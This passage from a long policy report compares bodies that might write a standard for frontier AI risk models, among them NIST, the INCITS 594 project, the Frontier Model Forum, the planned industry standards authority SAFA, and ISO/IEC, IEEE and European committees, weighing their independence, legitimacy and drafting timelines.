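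The order has two drawbacks for a standard on risk models. First, its threshold is secret, so a committee working in public can't refer to it, and a company can't show the readers of its risk model how its own limit compares with the government's. Second, the order creates no equivalent of the NRC. No federal approval exists, so the government can't offer a company an easier one in return for a better risk model.

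The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the test and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would give NIST a public role, but that role would concern who gets early access and have little to do with estimating harm.

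### Access and independence

The centre's access would help it draft a standard. Its staff have seen how test results change when a developer removes the safeguards, and they know which questions developers find hard to answer. They could use that experience to write requirements that are neither trivial nor impossible to meet, without disclosing any company's results.

But developers grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and the Commerce Secretary has made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government. For both reasons, it may hesitate to draft a requirement that developers strongly oppose. Its work with the NSA gives it expertise on cyberattacks that few civilian bodies can match, but may also put off foreign experts who remember that NIST published a random-number standard the NSA had reportedly weakened.

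Capacity is another concern. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, a small sum for a body expected to test frontier models and write guidance about them. The centre has since taken on more tasks, including an initiative on standards for AI agents, launched in February 2026. The initiative includes promoting industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Writing a standard for risk models would take staff time away from this work.

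It would also need people who can estimate how often attacks happen and how much they cost. The centre's publications are mainly about testing, and a good evaluator may have no experience of making such estimates. The federal government employs analysts who do, at the NRC and at national laboratories such as Sandia. NIST could borrow them for a few months, just as evaluators from other agencies already join its tests.

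The centre's direction also depends on who is president. Its purpose has changed along with its name, and FedScoop describes the renaming of both the centre and the consortium as a turn away from safety. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The centre has continued testing and has published work on severe risks since the second renaming. But a new administration could reverse a guideline in a few months, while it could not rewrite a standard that belongs to a private committee.

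### INCITS and project 594

INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is the private committee closest to this work. Under an earlier name it standardised ASCII, the code that represents letters as numbers. ANSI accredits INCITS, so it must follow ANSI's consensus rules. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, runs INCITS and provides its staff, and participants pay fees. INCITS members are generally organisations, whereas individuals vote under IEEE's individual method.

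Critics could easily object to industry's role as host. ITI, the trade association that runs INCITS, lobbies on AI policy and urges governments to encourage industry-led standards. Its lobbying interest doesn't decide how INCITS members vote, and ANSI's rules forbid any one interest from dominating. But ITI also represents some of the companies that the standard would cover, whereas ASME and ANS are societies of engineers.

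In June 2026, ANSI sought participants for INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The project is open to people from industry, government, universities and civil society. It covers the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the dangers they may pose to public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The framework is meant to apply "across the full risk management lifecycle".

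ANSI did not say who proposed the project. The two supporters it quoted were Rohit Israni, who chairs the INCITS committee on AI and runs the company CertientAI, and Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association. Meserole was due to moderate a panel on the project in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum has clearly backed the project from the beginning, whether or not it was the proposer.

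The work appears to be at an early stage. ANSI listed the document as "INCITS 594202x", where "202x" stands in for the year of approval. INCITS was still recruiting participants in June, and no draft seems to have gone out for public review. So people who want the standard to include requirements on risk models have a chance to join before the committee settles the document's structure.

The announced scope leaves room for quantitative risk models but does not guarantee them. A full risk management lifecycle includes estimating risk, so a committee could add a clause on how to justify a probability without changing the project's remit. But ANSI mentioned neither probabilities nor quantitative methods, and "framework" usually means a description of what an organisation should do at each stage. The most likely outcome is something like ISO/IEC 23894 rewritten for frontier AI, with attention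 to dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incident reports. That would fix several of the gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in the ISO standards. A and B could probably both comply with such a standard.

The INCITS committee on AI is also the American mirror committee for SC 42, so it decides the position that ANSI presents to that international committee. Once its members had agreed on an American text, they could ask ANSI to propose it as an ISO/IEC project. The proposal would then have to pass a vote in SC 42, where other countries might resist a finished American document, especially one that the AI companies had backed so early.

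### A NIST draft and an INCITS vote

NIST could write a zero draft on risk models, and INCITS could then turn it into a consensus standard. NIST would fill the role of ASME's project team, and INCITS that of its voting committee. NIST's draft would benefit from the centre's experience with unreleased models and from comments by people who would never pay to join a standards committee.

INCITS started its framework before NIST had written anything on risk models, which has already complicated this plan. NIST could offer its text as a section of INCITS 594, which would save time, but the text could then be approved only as part of a much broader document. If members spent a year arguing about safeguards, the clauses on estimation would have to wait. A separate companion standard would avoid this. The framework could require companies to estimate their risks, and the companion could set out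 what makes an estimate acceptable, much as IEC 31010 supplements the general guidance in ISO 31000.

INCITS could change the draft it received from NIST, and NIST acknowledges that its zero drafts will probably change once a standards developer takes them up. Company members might, for instance, remove a requirement for outside review of risk models. Because NIST publishes its drafts, anyone could compare the two versions and see which requirements the committee had dropped. NIST could also join the committee and object, and ANSI's rules would then require INCITS to answer in writing, though not to agree.

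NIST would not have to choose INCITS. Works of the federal government have no copyright in the United States, so another developer could take up NIST's draft if INCITS refused it or weakened it badly. A joint committee hosted by IEEE, for example, would make it easier for risk analysts from the nuclear societies to take part. A public draft would also survive a reorganisation of the centre, which has changed its name twice in about sixteen months.

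The sequence does less for the standard's standing abroad. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write frontier AI standards together, and rates a small group of like-minded governments high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy. One government working with one national committee would presumably score even lower on legitimacy. NIST could reduce the problem by inviting foreign safety institutes to comment on its draft before sending it to INCITS.

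The plan's weakest point is that it has no one to use the standard. NIST can't offer companies a lighter review, as the NRC offered nuclear operators, and Executive Order 14409 does not authorise any agency to require approval of new models. AI companies might still adopt the standard to satisfy customers, insurers or courts, or because a state or the European Commission accepted it. Until one of these incentives exists, companies would have good reason to send people to INCITS to shape the text but much less reason to finish it.

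## Could the AI companies' own bodies write it?

The AI companies already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that publishes work on severe risks. Three of the companies also plan a self-regulatory body, a type of organisation that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under a government agency. Either body could recruit the people who test unreleased models, because most of them work for the companies involved.

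### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members fund it, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which the founders and several philanthropists started with more than $10 million to support outside researchers. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. That information could help a risk analyst estimate how often people try to misuse a model, but the agreement is only between the members.

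The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. Four of the technical reports came out between April and August 2025 and cover capability assessments, risk taxonomy and thresholds, safeguards (which the Forum calls mitigations), and third-party assessments. The fifth, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks.

The June 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* comes closest in subject to a risk estimate. It covers how companies classify severe risks and where they set the capability thresholds that trigger a response. For example, a company might decide to add safeguards once its model can break into a mid-sized firm's network without expert help.

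Analysts A and B could apply that limit without disagreeing. They would run the same tests, see that the model had exceeded the limit and tell the company to add safeguards, and neither would have to estimate how many attacks take place in a year. This is an advantage when nobody trusts those estimates. But the limit doesn't show how much risk remains afterwards. Suppose the safeguards prevent four-fifths of the added damage. A would put the remainder at $2 million a year and B at $200 million, so they would still disagree about whether it exceeded the company's limit of $100 million.

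The reports therefore cover some of what a standard for risk models would need: which risks to consider, what test evidence to collect and how outsiders can check it. No title on the Forum's list mentions probability, uncertainty or expert judgement, although the reports may touch on them. The Forum also presents some of its work as provisional, with "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the titles of eight of its 18 briefs.

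None of these documents is a consensus standard. Outsiders can write to the Forum, but they have no vote and no right to a written answer or an appeal. The Forum doesn't appear to hold ANSI accreditation, and a voting group made up of AI developers would far exceed ANSI's one-third cap. The Forum seems to accept that another body should write the standard, since it has backed the INCITS 594 project instead of issuing its own.

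### Hassabis's proposal and the White House draft

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published nine days later, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

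Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would have to pay for top specialists and large amounts of computing power. Those costs come mainly from testing. A committee that only wrote requirements for risk models would need specialists' time but almost no computing power.

Within three days of Hassabis's post, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar proposal, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The government drafted an executive order, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government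 did anything more.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

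No major news outlet appears to have reported SAFA's launch by early December 2026, so it is still a plan, though its target date has not yet passed.

According to people familiar with the plan, cited by 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could include risk models, because the promises from Seoul left the method of assessment open. But none of the reports mentions estimates of likelihood.

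In September, the working group also disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself, since NIST's AI centre already does. Some members thought the centre lacked the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to supplement its testing. The membership rules were not settled either. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders had not said how SAFA would enforce anything.

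The people under discussion for SAFA's leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to NIST's AI centre. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring deep knowledge of frontier AI, but none of the people named is known for quantitative risk analysis in another industry, so SAFA would have to recruit that expertise separately, as IEEE's AI committee would.

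It is also unclear whom the rules would cover. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not expected to face the first round of assessments. SAFA would set the criteria for which models need one. A rival could therefore become subject to rules written by three of its competitors, who had also decided which models the rules cover.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a related point about new rules proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks argued that these rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders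 beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

Fixed costs matter especially for risk models, because a full analysis of the ransomware example takes about the same work whether the developer earns $20 million a year or $20 billion. The nuclear standard's capability categories would let a small developer whose model could do little harm use a simpler, less expensive analysis. Exempting small developers altogether would be riskier, because some small models are easy to download and strip of their safeguards.

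### What the SEC adds to FINRA

FINRA is a private body funded by industry fees. Public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board, but people who count as public members can acquire interests of their own. A Council on Foreign Relations publication reports concerns that this "composition drift" can move a board's attention away from the public's priorities.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA. FINRA must send its proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most take effect only if the SEC approves them. Before approving a change, the SEC must check that it fits the Act's aims and does not burden competition unnecessarily. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its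 own initiative. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If FINRA itself breaks the law, the SEC can suspend or cancel its registration.

Suppose SAFA had a rule that outsiders must review every risk model, and its members wanted to drop it after a costly year. If SAFA had a supervisor like the SEC, it would have to publish the change and explain it. Researchers and rival companies could object, and the agency could reject the change. Without a supervisor, SAFA's board could drop the rule immediately. A company that disliked the rule could also leave, because no law would require it to be a member.

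Government supervision would not turn SAFA's rules into a consensus standard. People who comment on a FINRA rule have no vote on it, and the SEC makes the final decision. But officials the industry doesn't pay do consider their comments, which partly makes up for the missing vote. An unsupervised SAFA would offer commenters neither a vote nor independent review.

The companies would also lose some protection from antitrust claims. Rivals who agree on rules risk breaking antitrust law, and a supervisor reduces that risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a nonmember dealer and refused to tell him why. An important reason was that the SEC had no power to review such a decision. In 1975, in a case about brokers' commissions, the Court found the exchange immune because the SEC did have power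 over the matter. A developer that lost customers because SAFA had refused to certify its auditor could try to rely on the 1963 case.

Amodei has asked governments for limited antitrust exemptions so that companies can cooperate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A 2004 federal law already provides a narrower protection. Under it, courts treat standards developers more leniently in antitrust cases if their procedures provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The law protects the developers but not the companies that take part in their work. SAFA could qualify only by adopting the kind of procedures that would make its documents consensus standards.

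No federal agency currently does for AI what the SEC does for brokers. Anthropic has suggested giving part of that role to the Department of Commerce, in a proposal that the law firm Baker Botts described in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department, regularly review the largest developers, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

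A dollar limit would make the choice of risk model a legal matter. If a judge added up a year's extra ransomware losses, analyst A's estimate of $10 million would be far below the limit. Analyst B's first estimate, exactly $1 billion, would equal the limit but not exceed it. B's second estimate, $1.36 billion, would exceed it because it includes new criminals drawn in by the AI. The judge would need some agreed way to tell which analyst had done the work properly. The bill is an early private draft, and Congress has several competing proposals.

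### The White House accord

The companies signed a weaker agreement with the government while SAFA was still being planned. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and has an internal team check that its controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

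An auditor working under these terms would ask whether a company's controls work as intended, which is a different question from how much harm is likely if they fail. A and B could each pass such an audit if the company ran its tests, watched for misuse and fixed the problems it found.

The promise to meet and agree on standards is more relevant. It brings Meta and Nvidia, whose chiefs had resisted a federal regulator, into discussions that SAFA's three founders would otherwise have among themselves, but it gives no place to universities, insurers, civil-society groups or smaller developers. Companies could use the meetings to write a shared method for risk models, which would be an industry code.

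A wider group made a similar promise in November. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments and agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. SAFA's founders are therefore already divided over one international effort, which two of them joined alongside their critic Cohere.

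### Who should pay for the text?

The Council on Foreign Relations article was published before the companies dropped federal oversight from their plan, but its criticisms apply even more to the revised plan. Its authors include Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser. They consider a body modeled on FINRA reasonable in principle, provided its designers resolve five questions.

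Their first concern is independence, and they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. National security is a problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every company's models would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be secret. On legitimacy, they expect allied governments to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded American body, and the public to distrust one that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

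The remaining questions concern access and measurement. Companies now decide for each release whether to admit evaluators, who work under non-disclosure agreements, and many people with the relevant skills work for industry. Measurement methods are also unsettled. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, testers often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate may no longer apply after the system changes.

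Security and access are smaller problems for writing a standard than for testing. A committee drafting requirements for risk models wouldn't hold unreleased models or secret findings, so spies would have little reason to target it, and it could do much of its work without guaranteed access. Independence and legitimacy matter more for a standard than for testing, because the standard determines which harms an analyst must count and which assumptions they must justify.

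The paper's main recommendation is to keep safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation separate from the start, in both structure and funding. Under this plan, companies could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Only neutral, non-industry money should fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", so that AI companies' money has no influence on them.

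Applied strictly, this rule would have excluded the nuclear standard, because GE and Westinghouse helped fund it by paying some of its drafters' salaries. If company staff could not take part on paid time, a committee on AI risk models would lose many of the people who know how test results can mislead. A looser version seems workable. Public or charitable money would pay for the secretariat, the editors and the independent members. Company staff could attend at their employers' expense, but their votes would be capped.

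Writing the standard need not cost much. A drafting committee mostly needs a few editors, travel money and fees for people without an employer to pay them. Hassabis's argument that industry must provide most of the money is therefore weak for the body that writes the standard, though it is strong for the one that does the testing.

### The companies' case for acting first

The companies can fairly reply that nobody else has acted. The White House told them to agree among themselves, and the US passed no new laws on the subject between Amodei's first public call for oversight in September and the end of November. The companies' staff have also investigated failed safeguards, so their rules might reflect how safeguards fail in practice.

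Amodei also believes that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says rivals then become more interested in that practice. As a recent example, he says Anthropic promised in September to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the industry. OpenAI had made the same promise within days of Anthropic.

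The nuclear industry is a better precedent for companies acting first, since ASME's drafters built on the reactor owners' own peer reviews. An AI equivalent would be a shared template for risk models that several companies tried on real systems and published with the results. Drafters at another body could then start from a tested template. But the reactor owners knew that the NRC would judge the result and could refuse a request that relied on a poor model.

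The companies' leaders doubt that voluntary action is enough. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and asked Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

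Experience with embedded evaluators shows that companies may deliver less than they voluntarily promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators' arrival but reports that the companies have not given them the full access the original promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets. A peer reviewer of a risk model would face the same limits on access.

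Mowshowitz also asks who would decide what a risk report has to contain and whether it is good enough. He doesn't see how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He includes Anthropic in this concern, because he says it wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another for its real policy. The objection applies whoever writes the standard, and the practical remedy is a reviewer who can challenge an analyst's choices and publish the disagreement. The auditors SAFA plans to certify could do this, but only if they had a standard to audit against and didn't depend on SAFA's founders for their certificates.

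## How long would each body take?

The auditors that SAFA plans to certify would have to wait for a standard to audit against. ISO/IEC gives its projects up to three years, and IEEE normally allows four. The first standard for the EU AI Act took almost three and a half years to go from the Commission's request to legal effect.

### Official and actual timetables

| Body | Official timetable | What happened |
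|---|---|---|
| ASME and ANS | In June 2000, ASME hoped to finish that year | Work began in January 1998; ASME issued the standard in April 2002 |
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | 18, 24 or 36 months | ISO/IEC 42001: British comments closed in January 2023; published in December 2023 |
| IEEE | Normally 48 months, with extensions possible | IEEE 7000: approved in June 2021 and published that September. P3396: authorised in September 2023, no draft by June 2025 |
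| CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) | Commission deadlines of April 2025, then August 2025 | First standard took effect in October 2026; risk-management standard begun in April 2024, public draft in May 2026 |
| NIST, then INCITS | None fixed | First zero draft after 16 months; INCITS 594 still recruiting in June 2026 |
| The companies' SAFA | Launch by early 2027 | No reported launch by early December 2026 |

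The ISO/IEC track lengths come from Roberts and Ziosi. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the same range of 18 to 36 months but cites Roberts and Ziosi for it, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. A list of new projects from ISO (2026) shows that a framework for describing AI systems joined the longest track in April 2026, so that track is still in use.

Part of that time is spent waiting for translation and voting. ISO registered a draft standard on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, on 17 September 2025. Translation took two months, so national bodies could vote only from 18 November to 10 February 2026, according to ETUC newsletters. The working group waited nearly five months after registration for a full set of comments. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards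 office, still listed the draft as under development.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, also took a long time to get from draft to publication. British comments on the draft closed on 2 January 2023, according to AI Standards Hub, and IEC (2023) gives the publication date as 18 December, almost a year later. The comment deadline fell about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of the drafting predated the systems that many organisations now use the standard to manage.

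An IEEE working group's *Operating Procedures* normally allow 48 months from authorisation to Standards Board approval. Publication then follows quickly. According to IEEE SA, the board approved IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021, and IEEE launched it on 15 September. Drafting is slower, and P3396, the AI risk project, had used 21 of its 48 months without producing a draft.

### The European delay

The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay to an already tight schedule, the size and diversity of the committee, and requests for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. That last problem would affect risk models most. He also pointed out that Europe has had worse delays, such as the revision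 of its cement standard, which had gone on for more than a decade. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

National bodies normally vote on a draft during the public enquiry, then vote again on the final text after the committee has revised it in light of their comments. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to publish without the second vote if the first was positive. The committee would then deal with enquiry comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also asked for a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would then see them for information and final comments.

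Many of the experts objected. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) calls the decision unprecedented and reports that critics thought it broke the bodies' own rules. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders. The committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan to take account of the concerns.

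Skipping the second vote does little harm when the members already agree. When they disagree, a national body that accepts a draft on condition that the committee fixes one clause may see the clause published unchanged. A first standard on risk models would probably receive many such conditional votes.

JTC 21 presented a new calendar in November 2025, with strict time limits for resolving comments. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The risk-management group was then working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text and hoped to finish the draft by mid-December. The draft went out for public comment in May 2026, about five months late. To save time, the group had set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of AI risks, which might have helped analysts decide which scenarios to model.

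The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the only one to have completed the whole route. The working group agreed its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC. The public enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January, and CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard took exactly a year to gain legal effect after the working group's agreement, even though that agreement was unanimous.

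If the risk-management draft moves at the same pace from its public release, it will take effect around spring 2027, about three years after work on it began. A standard for frontier risk models would start further back because the Commission hasn't requested one. In September 2025 the technical board also postponed all new JTC 21 projects outside the existing request until the committee had finished the enquiries on the requested standards and resolved the comments. If it took as long as the risk-management standard, a standard requested in early 2027 would take legal effect in about 2030.

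The EU had already changed its law to allow for the delay, partly because the standards were missing. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Frontier companies must already meet those duties without a standard, and the Code of Practice fills part of the gap.

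### Three years in AI

How much AI changes during a drafting cycle depends partly on how often one leading model replaces another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model stays in the lead for six months:

changes of leader = length of the cycle ÷ time in the lead = 36 months ÷ 6 months = 6

If a lead lasts only three months, there would be 12 changes. With leads of six or three months, there would be 8 or 16 changes over IEEE's 48 months, and 10 or 20 over the five years that ANSI ordinarily allows between reviews.

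A new leading model doesn't always require a new method, because it may be only slightly better at the same tasks. But even with six changes, the people voting on the final text would be using much newer models than the ones the drafters had tested. In the ransomware example, a drafter who started when AI could only write convincing emails might have written requirements for that step alone. By the time of the vote, AI might also be able to break into the network and move through it.

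### Which parts would age?

Supporters of a standard can reply that methods age more slowly than tests or thresholds. The nuclear record supports this, since the NRC's December 2020 guide still endorsed the 2009 edition of the PRA standard. But reactors change slowly, so the record is weaker evidence about how long an AI standard would last.

SC 42's own documents are a better test, and the results are mixed. ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, covers ways to treat unwanted bias in systems that sort data into categories or predict numbers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that it suits large language models, which produce text. This methods document was already behind the leading systems when it came out. Even SC 42's basic vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, needed updating. It dates from 2022, and by December 2025 national bodies had approved an amendment on generative AI and SC 42 was planning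 another on AI agents.

These documents became outdated because they assumed a particular kind of AI system. Requirements for the analyst can avoid that assumption. The rules A and B would have to follow on scope, baseline, evidence, expert judgement and uncertainty apply whether the AI writes emails or carries out the whole attack. Rules on outside review and documentation should last too.

Other parts would date quickly, including the conversion of test scores into success rates, the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability, the list of attack scenarios and any numerical threshold for capability. The structure of the risk model falls in between. Multiplying attempts by the change in success rate and by damage works while people launch the attacks and AI only helps them. It fails if AI agents launch attacks, because the number of attempts then depends on the AI. To avoid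 needing revision in that case, a standard could require analysts to say whether AI changes the number of attempts instead of prescribing the formula.

So the reply is right about much of what makes an estimate checkable, but not about the step that turns test results into probabilities. A and B's disagreement over uplift is about that step, and their dispute over unreported attacks is about the part the reply gets right.

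A risk model can also go out of date while the standard it follows stays current. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it was issued, because the model keeps changing. The standard would therefore need a rule on when to redo the analysis. Operators of new American reactors must upgrade their probabilistic risk assessment every four years, which would be far too long for frontier AI.

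### Ways to go faster

**Trial use.** IEEE can issue a standard for a trial period of up to three years while analysts test it. On the day it approved IEEE 7000, its board also authorised a trial-use standard for designing quantum algorithms, another young field. The working group still has to write a draft and win a vote, but members may accept imperfect wording more readily if they know it will expire. However, companies might hesitate to rebuild their risk models around a text that could change in three years, and regulators might hesitate to rely on it. Trials can also overrun, as the nuclear societies' Level 2 trial did.

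SC 42 can publish a Technical Specification without an enquiry among all national bodies, but the document has less standing. This route is not always quick. In April 2026 ISO put a Technical Specification on security and privacy evaluation on the 36-month track. SC 42's specification on risks in generative AI was an approved project by November 2025 and was still under development in July 2026. In Europe, complying with a Technical Specification could not create a presumption of conformity.

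Under continuous maintenance, a committee can accept proposals at any time and revise single clauses instead of waiting for the next full review. This suits the parts of a risk-model standard that go out of date fastest, such as guidance on test scores. It would not speed up the first edition, however, and because the text could change at any time, analysts and auditors would have to agree which version applied to a given estimate. Regulators might also fall behind. The NRC's 2020 guide endorsed the nuclear standard without its 2013 amendments, and the European Commission would have to review each European revision before citing it.

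**Adopting an outside text.** ISO/IEC can put another organisation's document through its fast-track procedure or its separate route for Publicly Available Specifications. Europe's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 gives an idea of how quickly a committee can approve a finished text. The European enquiry opened on 20 November 2025, and Slovenia published its national edition less than six months later, on 7 May 2026, according to SIST's *Information technology* (2026). But countries had already argued over that text at ISO. A document from an industry body would be new to most of them, and they would have little chance to change its structure. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these procedures bring less rigorous scrutiny and a risk of corporate capture, and are still slow compared with the pace of AI.

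They also consider addressing the problem of speed by letting newer bodies replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for the internet after ISO's attempts had little success. They reject this because AI companies, unlike internet companies, have little reason to write good standards without outside pressure, and the established bodies already have ties to regulators and auditors.

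The June 2025 paper favours leaving well-established, "trailing-edge" matters to the old bodies and "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations. JTC 21's experience since then supports the paper's doubts about shortcuts. The committee lost some of its experts' trust by speeding up its work, and a year later only one of its standards had taken effect. The paper is weaker on how long projects take, because it cites ISO's official tracks and its interviewees' views but doesn't measure finished projects.

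Risk models don't divide cleanly that way, because the lasting requirements and the ones that will soon be out of date apply to the same calculation. A committee could still keep the lasting requirements in the main text and put the guidance on test scores in a separate document that it revises more often. If appointed experts wrote the main text in nine months, as they did for the Code of Practice, and a committee then needed the year that EN 18286 took, the standard could be in force in 21 months. That is optimistic, because the code didn't have to be precise enough for an auditor to check, and every member of EN 18286's working group already agreed when its year began.

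## Who gets a seat, and can AI companies dominate the committee?

A committee working quickly favours members who already know the procedures and whose employers pay for their time. Large technology companies have far more such people than charities do. Suppose a biosecurity researcher at a small charity wants the standard to require outside review of every risk model. Her chances depend on who may join the committee, who can vote, what it costs to take part and which documents she can read.

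| Body | Who may take part | Who votes | Main costs | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE (individual method) | Anyone | Anyone interested who pays the ballot fee | Fee, travel, time | Ballot drafts, for a price |
| SC 42 | Experts appointed by national bodies; liaison organisations | National bodies | National membership fees, travel, time | Drafts at the enquiry stage |
| JTC 21 | The same, plus European partner organisations | National bodies | The same | Drafts at the enquiry stage, mostly for a price; no minutes or list of members |
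| INCITS | Mostly organisations | Member organisations | Fees, time | Drafts during public review |
| NIST zero drafts | Anyone, by email | Nobody; NIST decides | Time | All published drafts, free |
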